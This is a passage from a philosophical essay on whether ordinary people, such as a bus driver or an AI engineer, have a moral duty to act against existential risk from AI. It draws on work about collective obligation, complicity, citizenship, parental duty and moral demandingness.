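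A mistake about the direction of the effect is worse than a mistake about its size. If a campaign is as likely to raise the risk by 0.1 points as to lower it by that much, its expected effect is zero. With a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, each person's average share falls from 8 lives saved to 1.6. If the chance of helping is only 45 percent, the average share becomes 0.8 lives lost, and it would be better not to take part. A campaign might raise the risk by handing the lead to less careful developers, or by making AI safety so partisan that half the country rejects it.

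People who can't estimate these chances can still choose demands that are less likely to backfire. Letting outsiders inspect powerful systems would probably do some good or none, whereas a badly written ban could help or harm a great deal. But the safest demands may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

### A one-in-a-billion chance

In the original example, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the whole campaign makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The expected saving of 8 lives is each participant's average share, which amounts to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people rather than the certain rescue of eight. Many philosophers doubt that anyone should act on a chance so small, however much is at stake.

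Nick Bostrom (2009) used a story about a mugger who has forgotten his weapon to show how choosing by multiplying probabilities by values can go wrong. The mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward obtained by magic. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly false, but the mugger can always offer a larger reward. If Pascal follows the rule, some offer will be large enough that he must hand over the wallet. A rule that lets anyone take people's money by promising a large enough reward seems to be a bad rule.

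One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some limit, but the idea provides no basis for choosing the limit, and proposals differ widely. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, because he thought this was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, and such men don't worry about it. By his standard, the bus driver can ignore her one-in-a-billion chance, and also her chance of deciding an election by voting. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) proposed a limit of about one in two quadrillion, which is so low that she couldn't ignore either.

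Ignoring chances below a limit also gives odd results when people repeat an action. On a ten-mile drive, an American has very roughly a one-in-ten-million chance of dying. Anyone who ignored such chances would never fasten a seat belt, which would be a serious mistake over a lifetime of driving. Likewise, if each of the million people ignores her one-in-a-billion chance, the group gives up a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving humanity, which hardly anyone would call negligible. The mugger's offer, by contrast, isn't one of many small chances that add up to a large one.

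The one-in-a-billion estimate could also easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, because it is one guess multiplied by another. Airlines and insurers can measure very small risks because they have records of millions of flights and drivers, but nobody has a record of campaigns that did or didn't prevent extinction. People who compare many causes using guesses like this will tend to choose the one whose benefits they have overestimated most. They can correct for this by giving less weight to more speculative calculations and more weight to effects they can check, such as whether a legislator changed his vote.

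People may also reasonably prefer a smaller benefit that is certain. Suppose the bus driver could either save one person for sure or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion. The gamble saves eight times as many lives on average, but she would almost certainly save nobody. If a million people faced the same choice, together they could save a million lives for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone. Either choice seems consistent with these numbers. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than eight billion separate deaths will prefer the gamble, but someone who thinks mainly of the people she could have saved may not.

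The dispute matters most to people who would give up a career or their savings because of such a calculation. It matters less to the bus driver, who would spend only twenty minutes on a letter. She puts the risk at about 3 percent. If a campaign of a million people would remove 1 percent of that risk, her average share is 2.4 lives saved, which is an excellent result for so little time. If the campaign is 100,000 times less effective, her letter does about as much good as giving 12 cents to the malaria charity. If she would still think she ought to write it, her reason must be something other than the expected number of lives saved.

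## What could ground a duty to act

The bus driver's letter may do no more good than giving 12 cents to a malaria charity, yet she may still feel she ought to write it. Philosophers have mostly discussed this feeling in connection with climate change, another danger that no individual can stop. Their work suggests five reasons she might be right: she could help prevent a great harm with little sacrifice, she shares an obligation with other people, she pays for AI, she is a citizen, and she is a mother. Some of these reasons apply to AI much better than others.

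### Preventing great harm at small cost

The best-known argument for a duty to help strangers comes from Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972). Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it ruins her clothes. Singer thought the same principle required people in rich countries to give far more to famine relief. An argument about AI can start from the same place:

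1. If a person can help to prevent great harm at small cost to herself, she ought to do so.
2. An existential catastrophe would be a great harm.
3. An ordinary person can help to prevent one at small cost, for instance by writing to a legislator.
4. So she ought to do so.

The person at the pond knows that the child is in danger and that wading in will save him. The bus driver doesn't know whether AI puts anyone in danger or whether her letter would help, and the inefficacy objection gives her a reason to doubt that it would help at all. A low chance of success alone doesn't defeat the argument, though, since people ought to search for a missing child even when they will probably find nothing. The more serious difficulty is that the principle applies to thousands of other harms. If the bus driver wants to prevent harm, she should spend her twenty minutes on whatever would prevent the most,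 which may not be AI.

An ordinary person may be of more use elsewhere, like Parfit's fifth volunteer at the mine. Björnsson's *On individual and shared obligations* describes a passer-by who is too weak to help two people pull a drowning man out of rough water. The passer-by does better to make things slightly easier for another man who is about to reach the shore anyway.

So this ground supports a duty to do something about serious harms, but it leaves people a good deal of freedom over which ones. Philosophers call such a duty imperfect. Whether it favours the letter depends on how effective the campaign is.

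### A child whom nobody can save alone

The political theorist Elizabeth Cripps, in *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, imagines a crowd of holidaymakers who can save a drowning child only if most of them act together. Suppose the current is so strong that reaching the child would take a human chain of ten people, and fifteen are on the beach. None of them helps, and the child drowns. Most of us would blame them, but it's hard to say which duty anyone broke. No one person could have saved the child, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The fifteen together could have done it, but they are strangers with no way of making decisions as a group, so they aren't an agent in the way a company or a state is.

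If the people on the beach did have an obligation, the public may have a similar one about AI:

1. If people can together prevent great harm at reasonable cost to each, they ought to do so, even if none of them could do it alone.
2. The public can together get governments to reduce the risk from AI, at reasonable cost to each person.
3. So the public ought to do so.
4. When people ought to do something together, each of them ought to do her part or help to get the others to act.
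5. So each member of the public ought to do one of these things.

Philosophers disagree about how an obligation can fall on a crowd. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, thinks that people can hold one jointly, much as two people play a duet that neither could play alone. Her main example is a real case from 2011, when a motorcyclist was stuck under a burning car and eight passers-by lifted it off him after several failed attempts. A passer-by who considers only what she can do herself will see that she can't lift the car, and may just call an ambulance. If she considers what all of them could do, she will see that they could lift it, and can then work out her own part. Schwenkenbecher calls this second approach "we-reasoning".

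Doing one's part needn't mean doing what everyone else does. Schwenkenbecher imagines three people and a heavy table that takes exactly two people to lift. The three have a joint duty to see that two of them lift it, though no particular pair has a duty to do so. The third person does her part by staying out of the way. Likewise, a public obligation to restrain AI wouldn't require everyone to march in protest.

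Hindriks (2019), in *The Duty to Join Forces*, starts with something that each person on the beach can do alone, which is to recruit the others. Each has a duty to approach people, persuade them and then act with them. Once enough have agreed, they have a collective obligation to save the child. Hindriks (2023), in *When to Start Saving the Planet?*, adds that nobody has to wait until enough people have agreed. A person should act as soon as the prospect of success is good enough, by which he means that:

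- her action would raise the chance of success by a worthwhile amount
- the overall chance of success is high enough
- she has adequate reason to believe both of these things
- she has no excuse or justification for not acting.

How likely an action must be to succeed before someone has a duty to take it depends on the stakes and on how much the action demands of that person. When a child loses a teddy bear in a shopping centre, people may reasonably stop looking after a while. If the child herself were lost, even a small chance of finding her would justify continuing the search. Preventing human extinction would justify acting on an even smaller chance. But Hindriks also requires that a person's own contribution not be negligible, and a single letter may not meet that condition.

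Björnsson proposes that people share an obligation to do something if it is morally important and would reliably happen if they all cared as much as morality can demand. If everyone on the beach had cared enough about the child, they would have formed a chain, so they shared an obligation to save her. Sharing that obligation doesn't mean each person was obliged to succeed whatever the others did. In Björnsson's own example, some teenagers have chased a cat up a tree, and it takes two of them to put up the ladder. If only one is willing, she has no individual obligation to get the cat down, because she can't do it alone, but the group may still share an obligation to do so.

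These accounts work well for the beach, where everyone can see the child and knows what would save her. AI risk is much less clear. The public disagrees about whether there is any danger, and those who see one disagree about the remedy. Even if everyone cared about human survival as much as they should, some would campaign for a ban and others for beating China, so it's doubtful that the risk would pass Björnsson's test. Schwenkenbecher accepts that reasonable disagreement about what to do can cancel a joint obligation. Schwenkenbecher's *Joint Moral Duties* (2014) concludes that unorganised strangers rarely have such duties. In *Getting Our Act Together*, Schwenkenbecher describes how dozens of commuters in Perth, Australia, tilted a train to free a man caught against the platform, but admits that large, complex problems don't allow such clear conclusions.

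The objection shows that the public has no joint duty to bring about a ban, or any other measure that well-informed people dispute. It has less force against measures that nearly everyone accepts, such as independent safety standards. Schwenkenbecher also thinks that people who might have a joint duty each have a duty to find out whether they do, and that if they don't, they should help create the conditions for one or help in some other way. This gives the bus driver's brother another reason to spend an evening reading about AI, and gives the bus driver a reason to talk to him.

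### When the others stay on their towels

Cripps asks what each person should do when people who ought to act together haven't done so, and she distinguishes three kinds of individual duty. A mimicking duty requires a person to do what she would have had to do under a fair collective scheme. A promotional duty requires her to try to get the collective action started. A direct duty requires her to protect the victims or reduce the harm herself, perhaps with a few others.

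Suppose a fair plan for the beach would have put one woman third in the human chain. If she mimics the plan, she wades out to the third position and stands there alone. If she promotes collective action, she runs along the beach shouting for people to join her. If she helps directly, she throws the child a float.

Many people mean mimicking when they talk about doing their bit for the climate, though it looks absurd on the beach. They try to cut their own emissions to roughly what a fair treaty would allow. The attraction is that no one has to do more than her fair share because others are doing less. Cripps examines several arguments for treating mimicking as the main duty and rejects them all. She thinks promotion comes first, supplemented by direct help, because collective action would be more effective and efficient and would share the burden more fairly. She still thinks cutting one's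 own emissions is worthwhile, largely because it can persuade others.

No one can promote collective action in every possible way. Cripps (2020), in *Individual Climate Justice Duties*, suggests that a person should act with others who are already motivated, as far as she can without unreasonable sacrifice. She should consider how different groups' efforts fit together, where her own skills and influence would add most, and what others are likely to neglect. She should also change course if the facts change. Cripps imagines people on the mainland preparing to rescue fifty islanders before a storm. One big boat would be safest, but in some weather only small boats could make the crossing. If everyone else is preparing the big boat, even a woman whose skills best suit it should perhaps prepare a small one. Similarly, if most AI campaigners are demanding a ban, a newcomer might do more good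 by working for inspections in case the ban fails. Cripps warns, though, that under-resourced groups can also get in each other's way.

She concedes that a person could use up all the effort that can be morally required of them just working out what to do. She answers that people should settle for approximations and rely on groups that have already compared the options. The bus driver could choose a campaign group that seems sensible and do one thing it recommends.

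### Complicity, and where the comparison with climate change fails

Some people feel uneasy about paying a company whose own staff say that AI could kill everyone. Their unease suggests another argument:

1. People who knowingly contribute to a serious danger ought to stop, or to work against the danger.
2. People who pay for AI, use it or invest in it contribute to the danger from more powerful systems.
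3. So they ought to stop, or to work against the danger.

A contribution can be wrong even if it changes nothing, as with Parfit's dials. In another of Björnsson's cases, four people are pushing a car with a man inside over a cliff, and they don't need help. Someone who joins in just for the exercise still does something terrible.

Drivers are a little like that person, because the petrol they burn becomes carbon dioxide whatever anyone else decides. Kahn argues that people who contribute to harms of this kind have a duty to organise to prevent them. But only several thousand people, at a handful of companies, build frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. A customer's money reaches the models only through executives, who may spend it on a larger system, safety research or rent. A $20 monthly subscription comes to $240 a year, about one fifty-millionth of OpenAI's revenue of roughly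 $13 billion in 2025. People who use a free chatbot cost the company money, though they also give it data and help it impress investors. Someone who buys shares on the stock exchange usually pays the previous owner, not the company, and many Americans own such shares only because their pension fund bought them.

Complicity gives most users only a weak reason to act. They use AI for ordinary tasks such as writing an email, and a catastrophe would require many further decisions by other people. The reason is stronger for someone who directly finances a new AI company. It would be stronger for everyone if a company announced that next year's subscriptions would pay for a system that its engineers expected to lose control of.

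This difference from climate change affects all three of Cripps's duties. A fair climate scheme would require nearly everyone in rich countries to emit less, so individuals have plenty to mimic. A fair scheme for AI would restrict a few companies and ask little of anyone else beyond taxes to pay for inspectors and patience with delays to better models. Direct duties are also more limited. People can send money to flood victims, but extinction would leave nobody to help, although people could still prepare for smaller disasters, for example by supporting vaccine research in case someone engineers a pandemic. Promotion is therefore the most important of the three duties, and someone who only gives up chatbots does very little about existential risk.

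Giving up AI tools may still help a campaigner persuade people. Hindriks imagines a party guest who urges others to stop driving gas-guzzling cars for fun just after they saw him arrive in an SUV. An audience might be equally unimpressed by a chatbot-written speech against AI.

Partial success may also be worth less with AI than with climate change. Each tonne of carbon that people avoid emitting reduces warming a little. But if nine AI companies stop and a tenth builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, the nine may only have delayed it.

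### A say over risks that others impose

During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. The public had no say in that figure, because the project was secret. In 2026 people at AI companies spoke openly of risks thousands of times larger, but the companies still made most of the decisions themselves. Many people object to this whatever they think of the risk, and their objection can support a duty:

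1. People are entitled to a say over serious risks that others impose on them.
2. AI companies are imposing such a risk on everyone.
3. People can get an effective say only through their governments.
4. Citizens ought to help one another to get what each is entitled to.
5. So citizens ought to press their government to bring these decisions under public control.

The argument is for giving people a say rather than requiring their consent, which would be too strict a condition. A surgeon can operate only on patients who agree, but nobody can limit the risk of extinction to people who accept it. If everyone had to consent, a single objector could veto AI, and the same rule would have kept the first airliner from flying. A vote, or a regulator who answers to voters, is probably the closest possible substitute for consent.

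But a person may choose not to use a right. If the brother says nothing about AI, he seems to give up only his own say and wrong nobody. The duty therefore has to come from what he owes to others. Collins offers a basis for it in *Beyond Individualism*, where she argues that powerful, wealthy states have duties, and that their citizens have a derivative duty to make them meet those duties more fully. This applies especially to Americans, since many leading AI companies are in the United States. A Kenyan would die in the same catastrophe but can't vote in American elections, so an American who speaks up is acting partly for people without that vote.

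A duty grounded in citizenship doesn't settle what anyone should ask for. A man with an incurable disease may want AI to develop faster, and he too is entitled to a say, because delay would put him at risk. He could join the bus driver in demanding that Congress hold hearings and a vote, then argue against her at the hearings. States also have duties to house the poor and treat the sick, so citizenship alone doesn't give AI priority.

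### What parents owe their children

Many of the people who were most alarmed in September were parents, and they may have a reason to act that others lack:

1. Parents ought to protect their children's chance of a decent adult life, as far as they can at reasonable cost.
2. AI might destroy that chance.
3. No parent can prevent this alone, but parents might be able to prevent it by working with others.
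4. So each parent owes it to her own child to work with others.

Cripps (2017), in *Do Parents Have a Special Duty to Mitigate Climate Change?*, supports the last step with a story about several fathers stranded with their children in a place without schools. None of them knows enough to educate his child alone, but together they know enough, so each owes it to his own child to cooperate.

Cripps thinks the simple version of this argument largely fails for climate change, because many affluent parents could protect their own children in other ways, such as paying to keep them away from the worst-affected places. She relies instead on less obvious harms. Today's children will suffer if their own children and grandchildren are in danger, and they will have to live in a radically unjust world. The simple version works better for AI, because no amount of money would protect a child from extinction.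 Misuse of AI is an intermediate case, since a rich family might be able to wait out an engineered pandemic on an island.

Even if the campaign is effective, the bus driver's letter does little to protect her daughter in particular. It saves an average of 2.4 lives out of eight billion, so the chance that it saves her daughter is about 3 in ten billion. Fastening her daughter's seat belt for a single ten-mile drive does over a hundred times as much to keep her alive. If the bus driver's only duty to write came from what she owes her daughter, she would do better to spend the twenty minutes reading to her.

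If a million parents wrote, and their campaign removed 1 percent of a 3 percent risk, every child's chance of dying would fall by 3 in 10,000. That is about the same as an American child's total chance of dying on the road before the age of fifteen. Each parent therefore has good reason to want the others to write, and would be taking advantage of them if she didn't write herself. So the parental argument depends on the argument about collective obligation, but it also strengthens it, because parents owe their own children more than they owe strangers. The same duty limits how much time parents should give to the cause. Cripps illustrates this with Mrs Jellyby in Dickens's *Bleak House*, who is so busy with good causes that she neglects her children.

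### The bus driver and the engineer

Even if everyone has some responsibility, people don't all have the same amount. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2006), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, traced responsibility to people's part in social processes that lead to injustice. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) reports that the campaign against sweatshops inspired her theory. In her view, someone who buys a cheap shirt does nothing wrong, but her connection to the people who made it gives her a shared responsibility to help change how the industry works. Young was much more concerned with what people should do next than with whom to blame.

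In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young named four things that affect what a person should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability. By these criteria, the bus driver and an engineer at a leading AI company should do very different things.

| | Bus driver | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Power: influence over the process | A vote and a letter | Can refuse work, report dangers and speak from inside knowledge |
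| Privilege: what she gains from the process and can afford to give up | Gains little and has little spare time | High pay, and often shares in the company |
| Interest: what she would gain or lose from change | A safer future for her family, and perhaps a more secure job | A safer future for her family, but perhaps lower pay |
| Collective ability: groups she can act through | Her union, her church or her children's school | Colleagues whom the company can't easily replace |

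People easily overlook what they can do as a group. The bus driver's union already holds meetings and lobbies politicians, so persuading it to pass a resolution might achieve more than her letter. Employees of AI companies can do much more. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he was back within a week. Employees could use the same power to demand safeguards.

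The engineer also has a duty not to cause harm, which hardly applies to the bus driver. A bus driver who ignores AI for a year is at worst a poor citizen, but an engineer who trains a system that she thinks has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone needs to justify her own actions. She may say that she makes the company safer, or that someone less careful would take her job. Either could be true, but people in dangerous industries have always been able to say such things, so she should have evidence.

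Young's theory is about injustice, so it only partly fits extinction, which would kill rich and poor alike. It applies to AI best where some people profit from a risk that everyone bears, or where the people at risk have no say in it.

### Someone else's job

Airline passengers don't inspect the engines before they board. They pay for their tickets, their taxes pay for inspectors, and they expect the airline to obey the rules. Many people reasonably take the same view of AI:

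1. The duty to control a danger falls on those who create it and those who have the authority to regulate it.
2. In the case of AI, these are companies and governments.
3. Members of the public do their part by paying taxes and obeying the law.
4. So they owe nothing more.

Companies chose to build AI, and it seems unfair to expect a bus driver to give up her evenings because of that choice. Officials with expert staff will also usually do a better job of reducing the risk than she would.

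Sinnott-Armstrong took part of this view about global warming and found nothing clearly wrong with a Sunday drive in a gas guzzler. Hindriks objects that if a lack of control excuses drivers, it also excuses campaigners, and even the many governments that can't control the climate alone. The view that only those in control have duties would excuse nearly everyone.

The harder case is when the responsible bodies fail. Suppose a beach has a lifeguard. While she is doing her job, everyone else should keep out of her way. If she falls asleep while a child is struggling in the water, it is still her job to save him, and she will deserve most of the blame if he drowns. But swimmers who notice the child and don't wake her have also done wrong. Cripps similarly argues that parents must step in when others fail to act, whoever has the main responsibility. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*,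 goes further and rejects the assumption that justice is primarily the state's responsibility.

People disagree about whether the US government was neglecting the risk from AI in 2026. Congress had not banned superintelligence, and the president had called the fear of extinction a hoax. If the risk is as small as LeCun believes, a government that leaves AI alone is not negligent. If the bus driver's estimate of 3 percent is right, the government is tolerating a danger that it wouldn't accept from an airline or a power station. So someone who thinks the risk is tiny may well have no duty to act, but that is because little needs doing, and it would be true whoever was responsible.

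The public's options also depend on why a government fails. People can alert officials who haven't noticed a danger and put pressure on those who are unwilling to act. If a government can't succeed because companies in other countries would carry on, its citizens can press it to negotiate, but they have little influence over the result.

McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, tentatively suggests that when governments persistently fail to act on climate change, the worst that might happen is relevant to what people may do in protest. Applying this to AI would require care, because anyone with a frightening enough forecast could use it to excuse almost anything. The suggestion also concerns only what people are allowed to do, so even if the danger from AI entitled someone to block a road, it would not follow that she had a duty to block it.

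People who say that AI is someone else's job are right on the important point that ordinary people don't all need to become experts. But ordinary people should press those responsible to act if they aren't doing so. A bus driver can't test a frontier model, but she can ask her congressman who does, and what happens if a model fails the test. If she gets a good answer, she can rely on others to keep AI safe, much as she does with aircraft.

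## How much can be asked of a person

A bus driver who spends twenty minutes writing to her congressman about AI could do the same tomorrow. If she had a reason to write the first letter, she seems to have much the same reason to write a second, to spend Saturday recruiting her neighbours, and eventually to give up her job. Most people feel that the duty must stop somewhere before that point. Tangle's *Raised By a Doomer* (2026), an essay by a reader whose social media feed had filled with warnings about AI, is subtitled "On taking danger seriously without losing the life in front of you".

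Call this the middle position: an ordinary person should take the risk from AI seriously and do something about it, but need not organise her life around it. Almost anyone could agree to something so loose, so it needs spelling out. The middle position requires a person to:

- learn enough to form a rough estimate of the risk, and notice news that should change it
- give some time, money or political effort to reducing the risk, and not just once
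- do more if the risk proves greater than she thought, or if she finds that she can help more than most people can.

This position permits an ordinary person to keep a job that has nothing to do with AI, raise children, save for retirement, play tennis and sleep soundly. She may put another cause first, or do far more about AI than the position requires. It rules out refusing to look into the risk for fear of what she might find, counting her worry as a contribution, and neglecting her children for the cause. It doesn't cover an engineer who builds the most advanced models, because she has to justify her own part in creating the danger, and giving two hours a month to a campaign wouldn't do that.

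Some people will think this is far too little to ask when everyone might die, and others that it is too much to ask of people who can change almost nothing.

### When the stakes are extinction

Peter Singer's passer-by has only to ruin her clothes to save the drowning child, but his full principle asks for far more. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, was writing about nine million refugees from East Bengal. He complained that people in rich countries had not given large sums, demonstrated in the streets or even written to their representatives. His principle, applied to AI, gives this argument:

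1. If a person can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, she ought to do so.
2. Human extinction would be worse than almost anything else that could happen.
3. By working against it for another hour, she would slightly lower its chance, and she would sacrifice nothing of comparable importance.
4. So she ought to work for another hour.

The same argument applies to the next hour, and to each one after that, until another hour would do as much harm as good, perhaps because she is exhausted or about to lose her home. Singer accepted this conclusion about famine. He thought people ought to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering, though he allowed that those who wear themselves out become less effective.

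He also offered a weaker principle, that people must prevent very bad things unless doing so would sacrifice something morally significant. A new coat isn't morally significant, but reading to one's daughter probably is. Finley (2023) points out in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* that the weaker principle is still demanding. Most people watch many hours of television a week, and they could probably give up much of that time without sacrificing anything morally significant.

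Many philosophers respond with the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral theory must be mistaken if it asks this much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, the objection applies to any theory with a strong duty to do good, including some that forbid lying and killing whatever the consequences. Singer replied that if his conclusion clashes with ordinary standards, the standards may be at fault. People who consider a rich man very generous for giving away 5 percent of his income will naturally find it absurd to ask for half.

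Singer's principle concerns what a person can prevent, so the size of the catastrophe matters less to this argument than it seems to. If a campaign works well, the bus driver's average share of the result might be 2.4 lives saved, and she should probably write many more letters. If the campaign is 100,000 times less effective, her letter does as much good as a 12-cent donation, and the principle requires her to do hardly any work on AI. But she would still have to spend her time and money on malaria, as would someone who thinks the risk from AI is zero.

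Counting future generations raises the stakes further. Utilitarians hold that people should always do whatever produces the most welfare. Mogensen argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that this seems to imply that duties to improve the long-term future outweigh any duty to help people who are badly off now. A utilitarian who follows this reasoning might stop giving to malaria charities and still conclude that she is obliged to give nearly everything she has.

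### Extra weight for one's own life

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed a limit on such demands in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994, first published in 1982). He would let each person give her own interests more weight than other people's, by some fixed proportion. She could refuse a sacrifice unless the good it did others exceeded her own loss multiplied by that proportion. He argues that people don't see the world only from an impersonal point of view. They care about their projects because the projects are theirs, and a theory that requires them to drop a project whenever they could do slightly more good elsewhere leaves this out.

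How much this protects a person depends on how much extra weight she may give her own interests. Suppose she may count them ten times as much as other people's. A 40-year-old who will live to 80 has about 234,000 waking hours left, so a twenty-minute letter takes about one seven-hundred-thousandth of her remaining life. She may refuse to write it only if it would do others less than ten times that much good, which is about one seventy-thousandth of a life, or 7 cents at the malaria charity's price of $5,000 a life. Her letter was worth 12 cents even on the pessimistic assumption, so she has to write it. If she may count her interests twenty times as much, the limit rises to 14 cents and she can refuse, and nobody has a good argument for choosing ten over twenty.

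This calculation overstates how bad letter-writing is by treating twenty minutes of it as twenty minutes of lost life. A more realistic figure would make the letter even harder to refuse. Scheffler's permission therefore lets a person keep her career much more easily than it lets her keep her evenings free. But small demands add up. Someone who walks past an endless row of ponds with a drowning child in each, and must save every child because each rescue takes only a few minutes, will have no time for anything else.

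The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one solution, which is to let the required benefit rise with what a person has already given up over her life. The bus driver would then have to write her first letter but might be free to refuse the hundredth. It also seems right that someone who has given up little can be asked for more. People who retire after decades of working mostly for themselves often feel that they should "give back", perhaps because they have used up some of their permission to put themselves first.

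If most other people do nothing, Scheffler's view can require either more or less of her. She may have to go to a state legislator's public meeting if nobody else there would ask about AI, but she needn't join a campaign too small to achieve anything. The danger to her family makes surprisingly little difference. Her daughter's life counts for much more than a stranger's, but her letter has only about 3 chances in ten billion of saving her daughter, and that remains tiny even when multiplied by ten or a hundred to reflect the extra weight.

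In *Moral Saints*, Susan Wolf (1982) argues that a life like the one Singer describes isn't a particularly good one to aim for. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. Some saints would gladly give up everything else because they found their happiness in helping others, and Wolf suspects that such people have never really loved anything else. Others would still want the things they gave up, and she suspects them of something like self-hatred. Neither kind would have time to play the oboe well or read Victorian novels. Wolf concludes that "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral."

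Wolf anticipates the reply that people dislike saints because saints make them feel guilty. She admits that this explains some of the dislike, but points out that people are right to admire wit, skill and a love of music because these are good qualities. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, answers that real saints are nothing like the bland people she describes. St Francis is easier to think of as eccentric than as lacking individuality, and saints often have an exceptional capacity for joy.

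Wolf's argument gives people a reason not to make morality their only aim, but it doesn't establish how much they owe, and she doubts that any theory could. Her oboist can still spare two hours a month. The argument also applies less to someone fascinated by AI safety, because Wolf distinguishes a passion for a particular goal, even a moral one, from a desire to be as good as possible. Her argument doesn't depend on whether other people help. But if the danger would end all music and kill the oboist's family, her love of the oboe gives her a reason to do something about it.

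### A fair share

Liam Murphy thinks the problem with Singer's principle is unfairness. When most people do nothing, the principle requires those who do act to do the others' share too. The abstract of his *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) dismisses the more usual complaint, that the principle demands too much, as little more than "an affirmation of the status quo". Murphy would limit each person's duty to what she would have to do if everyone did their part. "Surely I should only have to do my own fair share," he writes in a passage quoted in *Give Till It Hurts?*

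For AI, that share would be very small. Suppose that governments and campaign groups could make good use of 100 million hours of the public's time each year, the equivalent of about 50,000 full-time workers. Split equally among some 270 million American adults, that is about 22 minutes each, roughly enough to write one letter a year. Murphy's limit therefore can't justify the middle position if that means two hours a month, because two hours a month is about 65 times an equal share.

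Singer had considered a similar argument, that he needn't give more than £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in his position gave that much. He replied that this would follow only if everyone else did give £5, and they weren't going to. Murphy's limit also gives strange answers in simple rescues. In one example, two passers-by, Jane and John, find two drowning children, and either adult could easily save both. Each ought to save one, but John walks away. According to Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Murphy accepts that Jane has no duty to save the second child. Most people find this very hard to believe. Jane shouldn't have to suffer because of John's failure, but as *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) points out, neither should the child, who has far more to lose.

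Horton's solution is to treat unfairness as one consideration among others, which gets stronger as the extra burden grows. Jane's complaint is weak if she only has to get wet again and strong if she would lose a leg. On this view, the bus driver can't refuse to go from 22 minutes a year to 24 hours because her neighbours do nothing, but she could reasonably refuse to give up her job for that reason.

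Finley blames the people who do nothing, because they wrong both those who need rescuing and those who have to do extra work as a result. In 2013 and 2014 the Italian navy's search and rescue programme saved about two hundred thousand people in the Mediterranean, and Italy asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. Italy could have thought both that it had a duty to save the people in front of it and that its neighbours were treating it unfairly. Likewise, a campaigner can resent the people who stay at home without concluding that she may stay at home too.

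Murphy's limit applies to what people owe to others in general, not to what they owe their own children. If the second child in the water were Jane's daughter, Jane would try to rescue her without considering whose turn it was.

### A duty with latitude

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1797 that people must make the happiness of others one of their aims, but that no rule can fix exactly how much they must do. This is an imperfect duty, like the duty to prevent great harm with little sacrifice. Kant also thought that a person couldn't consistently want everyone to give up what they truly need in order to help others. His view comes closest to the middle position because it requires a real commitment but lets people choose when, how and how much to act.

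If a person may always put off helping others until later, nothing seems to stop her from ignoring someone she could save by pressing a button. Some of Kant's defenders reply that a person who won't press the button hasn't adopted the aim of helping others at all. Kant also didn't think people could set this aim aside whenever they liked. They may limit it for the sake of another duty, as when someone helps a stranger less in order to look after her parents. By that standard, a person has good reason to miss a meeting about AI if she is looking after her sick father, but not if she just dislikes meetings.

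Kant gives no formula for what to do when others do nothing. The philosopher Schroeder suggests that imperfect duties belong to groups, which would explain why each member has some latitude. That works well while enough members are helping. If nearly all of them use their latitude to do nothing, the group fails in its duty, and it's hard to believe that each member still has as much latitude. Kant also thought that people have no direct duty to pursue their own happiness, because they already want it. On his view, the threat to the bus driver's own life gives her a motive to act, but her duty comes from the threat to everyone else.

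### If the risk were 50 percent within ten years

These replies seem reasonable to someone who puts the risk at 2 or 3 percent. But a person who thinks AI has an even chance of killing everyone within ten years believes she is in something like a war, and wars have changed what people expect of each other. During the Second World War, Britain conscripted men for the armed forces and, from December 1941, young unmarried women for war service. The standard rate of income tax reached 50 percent. By 1944, over half of workers were in the armed forces or war work. Few people now think these demands were too much to ask.

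In such an emergency, the four replies would still limit what can be asked of a person, but they would allow much more. Scheffler's permission might excuse her from the worst sacrifices, but not from giving up most of her evenings. Murphy's fair share would grow, because everyone would have more to do even if they all helped. Wolf could still say that a life of nothing but campaigning lacks something, but many musicians stopped playing in 1940 to help with the war. Kant's latitude would shrink, since few other aims are important enough to compete with preventing a probable catastrophe.

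Philosophers disagree about how far high stakes can override a person's freedom to live her own life. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue for giving priority to the far future, hold that people ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls this "an extremely modest principle", because most people already accept that high enough stakes can override even serious prohibitions. *Staking our future* argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting the claim that high stakes make personal freedoms insignificant. Both could be right, since very high stakes might oblige a person to give up an evening but not her career.

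People who worry about AI lack the clear direction that British civilians had during the war. The government told civilians what to do, made their neighbours do it too, and exempted miners, doctors and others whose ordinary work it needed. A woman in an aircraft factory could see what her work was for. An American who believed in 2026 that the risk from AI was 50 percent had no such instructions, and there might be nothing useful for her to do, however frightened she was. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that the chance of war had been between one in three and even. Ordinary Americans still had no duty to resolve the crisis, because they could do almost nothing about it in thirteen days.

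The same forecast also makes the time she would give up more valuable. If a mother has an even chance of only a few more years with her children, she loses more by spending an evening away from them.

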